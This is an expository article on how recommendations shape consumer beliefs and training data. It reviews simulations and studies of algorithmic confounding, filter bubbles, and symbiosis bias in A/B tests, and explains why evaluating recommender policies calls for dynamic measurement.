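# Feedback between recommendations and consumer beliefs, and what it means for evaluating recommender policies

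## Recommendations, beliefs and the two feedback loops

A recommender system is software that selects, from a catalogue too large for anyone to inspect, the few items that each person sees first. Netflix uses one for films, Spotify for songs and Amazon for products. Most recommender systems use records of what people have watched, bought or rated to predict how much a given person would like each item, then put the items with the highest predictions at the top of the page. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a common design in which the system learns a list of numbers for each viewer and each item from these records, and uses those numbers to choose what to recommend. They point out that such designs implicitly treat a viewer's preferences as fixed.

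A *recommender policy* is a rule for what a recommender shows to whom. The firm usually sets it, but a regulator can set part of it, for instance by forbidding *self-preferencing*, where a platform favours its own goods in rankings or recommendations. A firm or regulator that plans to change the policy needs an estimate of what the change will do.

### What a viewer believes about a film she has not seen

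Recommendations are most useful when people cannot judge a good by looking at it. Films, novels and restaurant meals are *experience goods*, which means a person learns how much she values one only by consuming it. A good's *match value* is how much a particular consumer would value it, as distinct from its general quality. An excellent gangster film is a poor match for someone who cannot bear violence.

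Before she watches, a viewer has only a *belief* about the match value, and the belief has two parts, an expected value and the uncertainty around it. Suppose she expects two films to be worth four stars to her. She is certain of one of them, while the other is as likely to be a three as a five. If the step from three stars to four matters more to her than the step from four to five, she will take the film she is sure of. Economists call this *uncertainty aversion*: preferring, at equal expected value, the good one is surer about. (The simulation papers call it risk aversion.)

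A consumer's beliefs about different goods are also related. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) represent each good as a point in a space of attributes and assume that a consumer expects goods close together in that space to have similar match values. She therefore learns a lot about nearby goods from experiencing one good, and little about distant ones. A change in beliefs about one good caused by learning about a similar one is called an *information spillover*.

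A recommendation can affect such a consumer in two ways. First, nobody considers a whole catalogue, so being made to consider a film raises the chance that she watches it. This change in consumption is the *exposure effect*. Second, a recommendation helps her learn about match value. It implies that a system with access to her past ratings predicts she will like the film, it often includes a predicted score, and it puts the trailer and synopsis one click away. The further change in consumption that results from what she learns is the *information effect*. Some theorists have modelled recommendation purely as exposure and others as information. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, the latest version of the same research, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report that the information effect is the stronger of the two, particularly among less experienced consumers.

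### One film, its sequel, and two loops

A viewer who has never seen *The Godfather* expects to like it moderately but is quite unsure, so she doesn't get round to watching it. Then a streaming service puts it at the top of her page, and she watches it and is delighted. She has now learned its match value and a good deal about *The Godfather Part II*, but hardly anything about *Frozen*. Her expected value for the sequel has gone up, and her uncertainty about it has gone down. A month later she watches the sequel without a recommendation. In this *consumer-side loop*, recommendation changes consumption, consumption changes beliefs about similar goods, and those beliefs change later consumption.

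Had she hated the film, she would also have become surer about the sequel, but surer that it was not for her. So the loop can reduce later viewing as well as raise it. If beliefs are right on average, the upward and downward revisions in expected value cancel across viewers, and what remains is the fall in uncertainty, which favours the sequel with anyone who is averse to uncertainty. (Even this is a little too neat. Revisions that cancel in beliefs need not cancel in choices, since good news cannot win over a viewer who was going to watch the sequel anyway, and bad news cannot put off one who never was.)

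The consumer-side loop can operate without a recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) uses a simulated consumer to explain an earlier finding that people consume increasingly similar items over time even without recommendations. A recommender changes where in the catalogue the consumer starts learning.

The service also logs the click, which shows that she watched *The Godfather* but not whether she would have watched it without the recommendation. When engineers next retrain the system, the entry counts as evidence that she and people with similar histories like crime films. More crime films then appear at the top of their pages, some of these people watch them, and the service logs those choices too. This algorithm-side loop, in which engineers train a recommender on behaviour that its earlier recommendations influenced, is called *algorithmic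 confounding*.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop with users whose preferences never change. To isolate the loop, it compares algorithms trained once with algorithms retrained at every step. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating the social effects of recommenders, includes a reconstruction of that comparison. The 2017 paper also explains why the usual test of a recommender misses the loop. That test hides some of the records and scores the system on how well it predicts them. If the hidden records come from people who were already following recommendations, the test favours systems that resemble the one those people were using.

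Both loops run through consumption, but one changes the firm's data and the other changes the viewer's beliefs. A firm can halt algorithmic confounding by no longer retraining its model, but it has no comparable control over what its customers have learned. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, make a related point about political and health content, where the beliefs at stake are opinions rather than match values. They describe a loop in which people's engagement affects what the system shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Only the first of these links depends on the algorithm. They found some evidence for each link but none for the closed loop, partly because different studies measure the same things differently. They also expect limits on any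 such loop, because people have only so much time and also hear from friends and family.

### The claim

In the introduction to their 2022 paper, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues compare algorithmic confounding to "an analogous feedback loop on the consumer side". Recommendations raise consumption now, consumption reduces people's uncertainty about similar goods, and lower uncertainty makes them more likely to consume those goods later. They therefore advise measuring a proposed policy's effect on later consumption as well as its immediate effect, especially where a firm tunes its recommender for profit and not only for consumer welfare.

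The mechanism can be real without justifying the advice. If spillovers are small or fade within weeks, a policy's immediate effect is very nearly its whole effect and the extra measurement is wasted. The advice therefore depends on how much later consumption changes, not just on whether it changes. The researchers ran their experiment on MovieLens, a free film-recommendation site, and randomised which films people saw recommended, so their estimates of the immediate effects are causal. Their evidence on spillovers is correlational, and they call it suggestive. They detected spillovers from films people had watched but none from films the site had only recommended. MovieLens also sells nothing, so the claim about profit, which is much of what interests regulators, has to rest on other evidence.

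### Policy, state and effect

π denotes the recommender policy. The *state* of the market at date t consists of consumers' beliefs, b(t), and the training data, D(t). If we ignore randomness, each period runs as follows.

- Recommendations r(t) follow from the policy π and the data D(t).
- Consumption c(t) follows from the recommendations r(t) and the beliefs b(t).
- New beliefs b(t+1) follow from b(t), r(t) and c(t).
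- New data D(t+1) consist of D(t) plus the record of r(t) and c(t).

Dean and colleagues' general template models each user and the AI system as dynamical systems, each with an internal state, a rule for updating it and a rule for turning it into behaviour. The output of each system is the input of the other. In their toy example, about boredom, a viewer's attention span next period is half of her current attention span plus the quality of the current video, and her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. With quality constant at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then rises to 1.5, watch time jumps at once to 3, because attention span is still 2. Attention span then climbs towards 3 and watch time towards 4.5, so the eventual gain in watch time is 2.5, compared with an immediate gain of 1.

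Let Y be whatever the evaluator cares about, be it viewing, profit or consumer welfare, and compare a new policy π₁ with an old policy π₀. The *static effect* of the change is

Y(π₁, b(0), D(0)) − Y(π₀, b(0), D(0)),

with the starting state the same in both terms. The *dynamic effect* at date t is

Y(π₁, b₁(t), D₁(t)) − Y(π₀, b₀(t), D₀(t)),

where b₁(t) and D₁(t) are the beliefs and data that would exist if π₁ had been running since date 0, and b₀(t) and D₀(t) those that would exist under π₀. At date 0 the two effects are equal. Afterwards they may differ in size or even in sign. Note that the old policy gets a moving state as well. People go on learning under it, so a plain comparison of before with after would credit the new policy with learning that was going to happen anyway.

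*Static evaluation* measures the static effect. *Dynamic evaluation* lets beliefs, training data or both adjust to the policy, which gives four cases.

| | Training data fixed | Training data adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs fixed | Both held fixed: swap the policy and measure the response before anyone learns or retrains | Only data adjusting: retrain repeatedly on users whose beliefs do not change, as in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues |
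| Beliefs adjusting | Only beliefs adjusting: run a frozen algorithm long enough for consumers to learn from what they try | Both adjusting: run the policy across a whole market, with retraining, and follow it over time |

The A/B test, the standard evaluation in industry, doesn't fit cleanly into any of these cells. A firm gives some users the new algorithm and the rest the old one, and compares the two groups. Both algorithms commonly train on the same pool of data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm that promotes recently published content. Its users' clicks on that content enter the pool and influence the old algorithm when it is retrained, so the new algorithm also affects the comparison group. This distortion is called "symbiosis bias". *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains that the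 pooled data match neither the data that the new policy would generate alone nor the data that the old one would. It proposes weighting each record by the estimated probability that it belongs to one group or the other. Keeping two separate pools would remove the bias, but firms often cannot do this.

Beliefs cause less trouble in this respect because they stay with the person who holds them. An experiment that randomises people and runs long enough will capture the consumer-side loop without a special design, at least if the two groups do not share what they learn. The main difficulty is running it long enough, since a two-week test captures only two weeks of learning.

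### Why profit matters

If a recommender is designed only to show people what they will like, an evaluator who ignores the consumer-side loop will probably misjudge the size of the benefit. A firm that wants profit also wants consumers to think well of high-margin goods. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that informative recommendations can also steer people towards the parts of a catalogue that are most profitable for the platform.

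This interest need not conflict with the consumer's. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a monopolist who chooses what a consumer tries in one period and, in the next, charges her whatever she then believes the good is worth. Suppose two goods each cost 2 to supply. She thinks A is worth 10 when it is worth 7, and she thinks B is worth 5 when it is worth 9. The monopolist's margin is 8 on A if she keeps overrating it, but only 7 on B if she learns its true worth. If later profits matter enough and experience is informative enough, the monopolist therefore keeps her from learning that she overrates A. It can do so by bundling A with something she underrates, so that the good and bad surprises cancel and she has no reason to revise her beliefs. If she instead thought A was worth 8, its margin would be only 6, and the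 monopolist would do better by helping her discover B's true worth.

Beliefs can also make a promotion look useless when it is profitable. In *Learning to Choose with Categories*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2024) consider a platform whose own brand covers a good product, worth 4 to the consumer, and a bad one, worth 0, each on offer half the time. A competitor's product is always worth 3, and shopping elsewhere is worth 2.5. The consumer doesn't distinguish between the platform's products and values the brand at the average of her experiences with it. With no promotion, that average is 2, so she buys from the competitor. If the platform hid the competitor whenever the good product was on offer and her beliefs stayed fixed at 2, she would shop elsewhere at those times. The platform would gain nothing, and she would be slightly worse off.

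The result reverses once beliefs adjust. Occasional trials of the good product raise the brand's reputation until it matches the competitor's at 3. The consumer then buys the good product every time, and the bad one a third of the times it is offered. Her average payoff returns to 3, and it is the competitor that loses sales. But if the platform can promote at random at no cost, it does even better by also promoting the bad product a little under three-fifths of the time, which lowers her average payoff to about 2.6.

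## Simulations of algorithms trained on their own influence

A confounder affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which makes part of the link between them misleading. In algorithmic confounding, the confounder is a viewer's taste, which affects both what the system recommends to her and what she watches. A service's logs contain her choices but not her tastes, whereas in a simulation the researchers set the tastes themselves. They can therefore measure how far recommendations move choices away from those tastes.

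### A hundred users who know almost everything

Chaney and colleagues simulated a community of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each time step. Twenty numbers describe each user's preferences, and twenty describe each item's attributes. Some preferences are much more common than others, but the attributes are spread about evenly across the catalogue, so a user with rare tastes can still find items that suit her. A user's true utility from an item, which corresponds to match value, lies between 0 and 1. It is the product of the two lists of numbers plus a very small random variation, and it never changes.

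Before she chooses, the user knows on average 98% of an item's utility. The system knows none of it. She then picks the item with the highest value of

known utility × (position in the list)^−0.8.

The second factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so she will pick the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much to her. She consumes one item at each step and never the same one twice. These users hardly need advice about what they would like, but they depend heavily on what the system shows them. In the terms used earlier, the recommender has an exposure effect and no information effect.

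The simulation compares six ways of ordering the list:

- Popularity ranks items by how many people have consumed them, and gives everyone the same list.
- Content filtering matches an item's known attributes with preferences it has estimated for each user.
- Matrix factorisation is the common design described earlier, with a learned list of numbers for each user and item.
- Social filtering favours what a user's connections have consumed, where the simulation connects users with similar preferences.
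- Random ordering and an "ideal" ordering by true utility serve as benchmarks.

New items also appear among the recommended ones in every list, to stand for whatever people find without the recommender's help.

Under single training, users spend 50 start-up steps choosing from new items in random order. The researchers then train each algorithm once and observe users for another 50 steps. Under repeated training, the start-up lasts ten steps, and the algorithms retrain on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90. (The paper at one point gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100.) The researchers average every result over ten simulated worlds.

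### More alike than they need to be

Chaney and colleagues measure homogeneity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If each has consumed 50 items and they share 25, the index is 25/75, or one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers subtract the overlap that the same two users would have under ideal recommendations. They do this first for pairs that the system represents as most alike, then for random pairs.

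They measure utility as what users get from the items they consume, relative to the ideal platform. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when people consume all items equally often and approaches 1 when a single item accounts for nearly all consumption. If people consume three items once each and a fourth five times, the coefficient is 0.375.

The paper graphs its results and describes their direction but doesn't state effect sizes. After a single training, similar users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing. Among random pairs, the popularity recommender had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering, which were about equal. Content filtering had the smallest effect but still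 pushed overlap above the ideal level.

The evidence that the loop decreases utility is weaker than the paper's title implies. Homogeneity grew without a corresponding gain in utility, and the users who fell furthest short of the ideal tended to be the most homogenised. This comparison between users doesn't establish that homogenisation caused the loss, because a system that represents an unusual user badly might well give her a list that is both poor and too similar to her neighbour's.

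Concentration did not simply follow homogenisation. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less equally over the catalogue. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews evidence that recommenders broaden what each person explores while concentrating total demand.

Some of the difference in homogeneity could come from two other differences between the schedules, rather than from retraining. Single training gives an algorithm five times as many start-up steps of data from before any recommendation, and it leaves the algorithm unable to recommend anything released later. A preliminary trial by Chaney and colleagues is more informative. When they reweighted the training data to correct for the influence of recommendations, utility rose and homogenisation fell under repeated training, as one would expect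 if the data were the cause.

### What the reconstruction reproduced

*T-RECS* rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials of each recommender under each schedule. Repeated training again produced much more homogenisation than single training, and random recommendations again stayed close to the ideal. After a single training, homogeneity under most recommenders rose at first, then fell or rose more slowly, so the return to the ideal was less uniform than in the original.

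This check was not fully independent. The description left many details open, such as whether a new item could reappear in a user's list, so the team tried many specifications and chose the one whose results most resembled the published ones. This shows that a reasonable reading of the description produces the original pattern, but other readings may not.

They also varied supply, which the original had held fixed, by having creators shift their new items towards whatever users had just consumed. Each creator's range narrowed over time under every recommender, most of all under popularity and social filtering. It narrowed even when recommendations were random, so creators who follow demand can specialise without an algorithm causing them to.

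### Users who never learn

In both simulations, a user who watches *The Godfather* learns nothing about *The Godfather Part II*, and on average still knows 98% of the sequel's utility. The training data D(t) grow at every step, but beliefs b(t) remain at b(0).

Consumers in these simulations do not learn, so their learning cannot explain any homogenisation that appears. This is an advantage for studying algorithmic confounding but a serious limitation for judging a real service, where consumers who learn from what they try can also come to consume more alike. The simulations cannot show how much of the homogenisation would come from consumers' learning and how much from the algorithm's training. The wider literature also separates these two loops. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes loops that run through a model's training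 from loops in which users change their preferences, and selects its studies mainly from the first kind.

### When two recommenders share their data

A real service has no ideal ordering to compare its recommendations with, so it relies on A/B tests. When both algorithms in a test train on pooled data, the bias described earlier can be large enough that the worse algorithm wins.

Suppose a service has two new films, G and B. G would appeal to 80% of viewers and B to 20%, but the service doesn't know this. So far, one viewer has seen G and disliked it, and another has seen B and liked it. A *greedy* algorithm always recommends the film with the better average rating so far. An *exploring* algorithm does the same for nine viewers in ten and picks a film at random for the tenth.

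On its own, the greedy algorithm recommends B to everyone. B's average sinks towards 20%, but G's average stays at zero, so the algorithm never tries G again and pleases only 20% of its viewers. The exploring algorithm's random picks soon show that G is better. From then on, 95% of its viewers see G and 5% see B, so it pleases 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% of them.

Now let the two compete on pooled data. The random picks correct the average that the greedy algorithm relies on, so it switches to G for everyone and pleases 80%. It wins the test by three points. The firm adopts it, and the next time a good film starts badly there is no exploring algorithm left to put the record right. (With a luckier start, the greedy algorithm would have pleased 80% unaided. It is the worse choice on average only if more than one start in twenty goes wrong.)

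*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves a general version of this result. It measures performance by *regret*, the total shortfall relative to always recommending the best option. A greedy algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm. In simulations with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the greedy algorithm performed worse than the exploring one when each ran alone, but better when they shared data. The ranking reverses when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it is worse because it explores too much, since its users are still given the extra experimental recommendations.

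The paper also proposes a warning sign for engineers, who usually raise a new algorithm's share of traffic in stages. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, they should distrust the comparison. In the film example, the warning would come late, because even a small exploring group would soon correct the greedy algorithm's mistake.

### Evidence of symbiosis bias

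*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of interference on a large commercial recommender, using the test mentioned earlier, in which a new algorithm promoted recently published content. The firm had assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other, a quarter of them to the new one. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose past consumption overlapped more with the treated countries consumed more recent content during the test. Overlap made almost no difference among the treated countries.

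One would expect this if data from treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. But it is a correlation from comparing each country before and during the test, and countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends. The researchers do not regard it as rigorous causal evidence.

They do make a useful distinction between the loops in such a test. The loop within each algorithm would still operate after a full launch, so the test should include it. The loop between the two algorithms would disappear, so the test should cut it. To compare ways of doing this, they model the outcome for user i as

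Y(i) = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ)M + Σⱼ w(i,j) γ(zᵢ,zⱼ).

Here zᵢ is the algorithm that serves user i, β is its direct effect, and δM is the benefit of having M items to recommend. The sum represents what the algorithm learns from other users. The weight w(i,j) measures how much user j's behaviour informs user i's recommendations, and γ(a,b) is the value to algorithm a of data that algorithm b generated.

To compare the remedies with invented numbers, suppose that each user's weights add up to 1, and that data from an exploring algorithm is worth 10 points to either algorithm while data from a greedy one is worth 2. If launched across the whole service, the exploring algorithm would gain 8 points more from its data than the greedy one would. In an evenly split test with pooled data, both would gain 6 points, so the difference would disappear.

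Under *separate data*, each algorithm trains only on data from its own group. The exploring algorithm then gains 5 points and the greedy one gains 1. The test recovers only half of the true difference because each model has half the data it would have after launch.

*Clustering* assigns each group of similar users to the same algorithm. If a quarter of the weight still runs between clusters, the gains are 9 and 3, and the test recovers 6 of the 8 points. With these numbers, clustering beats separate data whenever less than half of the weight runs between clusters. But the test is less precise, because it compares clusters instead of individuals. By the researchers' rough calculation, the error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 100 would make it about ten times as large.

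A third design divides the items as well as the users, and shows each group only its own items. This cuts the link more thoroughly but shrinks both catalogues, which reduces the performance of some algorithms more than others.

Brennan and colleagues also tested all three designs in a simulation modelled on that of Chaney and colleagues. In the worst cases, pooled data made an algorithm's consumption rate look nearly ten times as high as it would have been if the algorithm had run alone. All three designs reduced the bias in the main comparison. Dividing users and items reduced it most and clustering least, though clustering did not introduce a new bias in the opposite direction. This order changed when the researchers made users' preferences fall into more distinct clusters, and dividing users and items then gave the most biased estimate for one pair of algorithms.

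### What it costs to reweight or separate the data

Weighted training keeps all the data but changes how much each record counts. Suppose a new algorithm shows short videos to 30% of its users and the old one shows them to 60%. In an evenly split test, 45% of the pooled records concern short videos, and one third of those come from the new algorithm, compared with half of all records. When training the new algorithm, each short-video record therefore gets a weight of 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or 2/3, which brings their share back to 30%. In practice, engineers have to use an additional model to estimate the probability that a given record came from the new algorithm, which Brennan and colleagues consider difficult on a real service.

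*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* tests the method on a simulated video platform. The platform ranks videos by their predicted chance of being finished and predicted viewing time, and the new algorithm gives slightly less weight to the chance of being finished. The prediction models use the same coefficients for short and long videos, so the mix of videos in the training data affects their predictions. The table shows the errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, over 100 simulated tests. The last column comes from tests of two identical algorithms, in which a sound method would report a difference about 5% of the time.

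| Training during the test | Average error, half of users on the new algorithm | Standard deviation between tests | Average error, a fifth of users on it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | 0.1 | +1.3 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 45% |

Training each algorithm only on its own data works well on average when the test splits users evenly, but a single test can easily be off by 1.5 points, nearly as much as the error from pooling the data. When only a fifth of users get the new algorithm, its model has too little data, and the average error is larger than with pooling. Freezing both models doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the feedback loop within each algorithm as well as the one between them.

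The false alarms instead arise because the usual significance test treats users as independent, even though everyone in a group receives recommendations from the same model. If that model drifts by chance, the whole group's outcomes shift. With separate data, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.1 points, but the true spread was 1.5 points. Weighting has the same problem, though it is less severe for the other two outcomes, viewing time and completion, where its false-alarm rates were 9% and 11%. So a firm that adopts weighted training also needs a better way to calculate its margin of error.

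### Small tests and filtered records

Free-riding on exploration can make a new algorithm look better than it is, but a small test can make it look worse. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes tests at the gaming platform Roblox in which a small group received a new design while most users stayed with the old one. Most of the training data then reflect the old design, and content that the new one favours may never get enough exposure to become popular.

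A new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before either of its two launch phases, but a positive effect after both. Changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains in testing and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases. They report that creators updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, so some of the later gain may have come from those updates rather than from training data. They recommend including a stage with an even split to see whether the estimated effect grows with exposure.

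*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) looks for a compromise between training rival models on pooled data and training them on separate data. It studies online advertising, where an algorithm chooses an advertisement and bids for the space to show it, and the advertiser gets a record only if the bid wins. The paper's filter lets a model train on a rival's record only if the model would have ranked the same advertisement highly enough and would not have bid much less for the space.

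A simulation measured how far each trained model's choices departed from those of a model that had served all the traffic alone. On the scale used, the distance was 6.61 when the models trained on pooled data and 0.80 when each trained only on its own. It was smallest, at 0.51, when each model also trained on the records from its rival where both models would have chosen the same advertisement, about 22% of the rival's data.

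A live test for a single advertiser gave each of five models a fifth of the traffic for three days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, which had trained without interference, 9.73 for the pooled version and 10.74 for the separate version. The lower costs would be misleading as a measure of savings because the model behaves differently on its own. A version that filtered records only by bid came closest to the reference, at 20.02. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily, from 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and from 5.95 to 20.08 for the pooled version.

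Filtering by bid alone had not improved results in the simulation, where the models disagreed mostly about which advertisement to show. Oh and colleagues conclude that the best filter depends on the setting, but the intervals are so wide that chance could also explain why a different filter came out ahead. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that no single test design will be best under every form of interference.

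## A simulated consumer who learns from each choice

Retraining cannot be the only reason people's viewing narrows, because viewing also narrows among people who ignore the recommender. The evidence comes from *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), in which Nguyen, Hui and colleagues studied records from the site MovieLens. They were looking for a *filter bubble*, a term the writer Eli Pariser had coined in 2011 for the danger that personalisation would cut people off from anything unlike what they already read and watched.

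### Viewers who narrowed by themselves

The records went back 17 years. According to IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation algorithms*, a consultancy's summary of the study, they covered 217,267 users, about 20,000 films and 20 million ratings. The researchers measured how similar two films were using the "tag genome", which describes a film's content through labels that users supplied.

In a post about the work, Nguyen (2014) explains how the researchers followed each user over time. They discarded her first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn her tastes, and the next three months of ratings, because she might still have been rating films she had seen before she joined. They then divided the rest of her history into blocks of ten ratings and compared its beginning with its end. They classed users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks as followers and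 those who never took any as ignorers, and left everyone else out of the comparison.

The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films that people rated. But contrary to what people worried about filter bubbles would expect, the choices of users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those of users who ignored them, and the users who followed them also gave higher ratings.

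Much of the debate does not distinguish between these two kinds of narrowing. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), analysed 40 empirical studies and found that some look for a bubble in what the system shows, some in what users do, and some in a spiral where preferences reinforce themselves. They also found that the literature concentrates on the algorithm, but this focus does little to explain why the consumers who ignored recommendations narrowed.

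The 2014 comparison can't establish that recommendations kept the followers' viewing broad, because users sorted themselves into the two groups. Nguyen's later dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), found that people with different personalities want different amounts of diversity in their recommendations. People who like variety may also be more likely to follow recommendations.

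Even the narrowing depends on which of a user's ratings one starts from. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) looked at users from 2015 to 2018 and found that nearly 90% of their first 15 ratings fell in their three favourite genres, compared with just over 70% of their last 15. This apparent broadening is weak evidence, because the researchers picked each user's three genres from those same first 15 ratings, so the share was almost bound to fall. Nguyen and colleagues discarded these early ratings.

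Nguyen offered an explanation to Communications of the ACM. An unknown film costs two or three hours, so people avoid the risk of trying one. A confident prediction from the system lowers the risk, and they try it after all. If this is right, recommendations should do less to broaden consumption where a bad choice costs less. Music may be such a case. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of Spotify in which the listening that users directed themselves was more diverse than the listening that the algorithm directed. A dull song wastes three minutes. (The survey classes both the Spotify study and the MovieLens one as observational, so neither settles the matter.)

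### How one film changes beliefs about the next

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, the simulation paper by Aridor and colleagues, turns much the same explanation into a model. Its users have fixed tastes but do not know them. User i's value for item n, which is her match value, has two parts:

x(i,n) = v(i,n) + β·v(n).

The first part is idiosyncratic, meaning specific to her. The second, v(n), is the same for everyone and is weighted by β. If β is 0, other people's ratings don't help predict what she will like. If the two parts are equally uncertain, the common part accounts for half of her uncertainty when β is 1 and 96% when β is 5.

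The items sit in a ring, and the distance d between two items is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. Before the consumer has tried anything, her uncertainty about each item has variance σ², and the correlation between two items is ρ^d, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, and items five steps apart have a correlation of about 0.03. These correlations measure the information spillover between similar goods. To support the assumption that such spillovers exist, Aridor and colleagues cite a study of food-delivery orders in which customers generalised from one meal to similar ones.

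When she consumes an item she learns its value exactly. Her beliefs about an item d steps away then change as follows:

- new expected value = old expected value + ρ^d × (value she got − value she expected)
- new variance = σ² × (1 − ρ^(2d))

The surprise appears only in the first line, so her uncertainty about the film's neighbours falls by the same amount whether she loved the film or hated it. This follows from the assumption that beliefs are normally distributed (Gaussian), which the authors chose partly because it makes updating simple.

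After several choices she has to combine what she learned from each. Let C stand for the items she has consumed and R for the rest, μ for her initial expected values, c for the values she got, and Σ for the table of variances and covariances that she began with. Her beliefs about the remaining items are then

μ_new = μ_R + Σ_RC Σ_CC⁻¹ (c − μ_C)

Σ_new = Σ_RR − Σ_RC Σ_CC⁻¹ Σ_CR.

The inverse, Σ_CC⁻¹, prevents double counting. She learns less about a third film from two very similar films than from two dissimilar ones, because much of the information in the second similar film was already in the first.

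It remains to say how she chooses. Her *certainty equivalent* for an item is the sure value she would accept in exchange for the gamble of trying it. With normal beliefs and the utility function in this model, it is

δ = expected value − ½ × γ × variance,

where γ measures her uncertainty aversion. At γ = 1, an item with an expected value of 1 and a variance of 1 is worth a certain 0.5 to her. In each period she takes the untried item with the highest δ.

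### The four-item example

Aridor and colleagues illustrate the rule with a ring of four items, numbered 0 to 3. Items 1 and 3 are next to item 0, and item 2 is opposite it. Suppose σ = 1, ρ = 0.5, and the user expects 0 from every item. All four look the same to her, so she picks item 0 arbitrarily. The table shows her beliefs afterwards.

| | Expected value if item 0 was worth 0.5 | Expected value if item 0 was worth −0.5 | Variance in either case |
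|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Item 2 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 15/16 |

After a good first experience, the neighbours have both the higher expected value and the lower variance, so she stays nearby however she feels about uncertainty. If she then tries item 1 and it is also worth 0.5, it exceeds her expectation of 1/4 by only 1/4. This experience raises her expected value for item 2 from 1/8 to 1/4 and lowers the variance from 15/16 to 3/4, which extends the familiar region by one step and makes item 2 exactly as attractive as item 3.

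After a bad first experience the two considerations conflict. The far item now has the higher expected value, but she is less sure about it. She stays with a neighbour if its certainty equivalent is higher:

−1/4 − ½γ(3/4) > −1/8 − ½γ(15/16).

The difference in variance is 3/16, so moving the γ terms to one side gives (3/32)γ > 1/8, or γ > 4/3. A user with γ above 4/3 watches something similar to the film she has just disliked because she is more certain of what she will get, while a user with γ below 4/3 switches to item 2.

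By the same algebra, still with σ = 1, she stays nearby after a disappointment of size y if γ > 2y/(ρ(1 + ρ)). Doubling the disappointment doubles this threshold, so a bad enough film will drive away almost anyone. Stronger correlation lowers the threshold because the disappointment reduces her estimate of the far item almost as much as her estimate of the near one, leaving less to gain by moving. At ρ = 0.9 and y = 0.5, a γ of 0.59 is enough to keep her nearby.

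The model makes the user consume something in every period, so it can describe which films she watches but not how many. At γ = 2, every item is worth −1 to her before she has tried anything. After the disappointment, the neighbours are still worth −1 and the far item is worth −1.06. If she could watch nothing and get 0, she would. The argument for dynamic evaluation starts from the premise that recommendations raise consumption, which this model cannot test.

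### Two hundred items and three kinds of advice

The full simulation has 200 items, and each user consumes 20 of them. Aridor and colleagues tried five values of γ from 0 to 5, five of σ, six of ρ from 0 to 0.9 and six of β from 0 to 5, which makes 900 combinations. For each combination they ran 100 populations of 100 users, or nine million simulated users in total. Catalogues of 100 and 500 items gave similar results.

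They compared three regimes:

- With *no recommendation*, a user has only her initial beliefs and her own experience.
- With *recommendation*, the system knows the common part of every item's value exactly, but not her idiosyncratic part. It combines the common part with her beliefs to advise her.
- With an *oracle*, the system knows what every item is worth to her and always points her to the best one left.

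In all three, the consumer can choose from the whole catalogue, so a recommendation has an information effect but no exposure effect. The reverse is true in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

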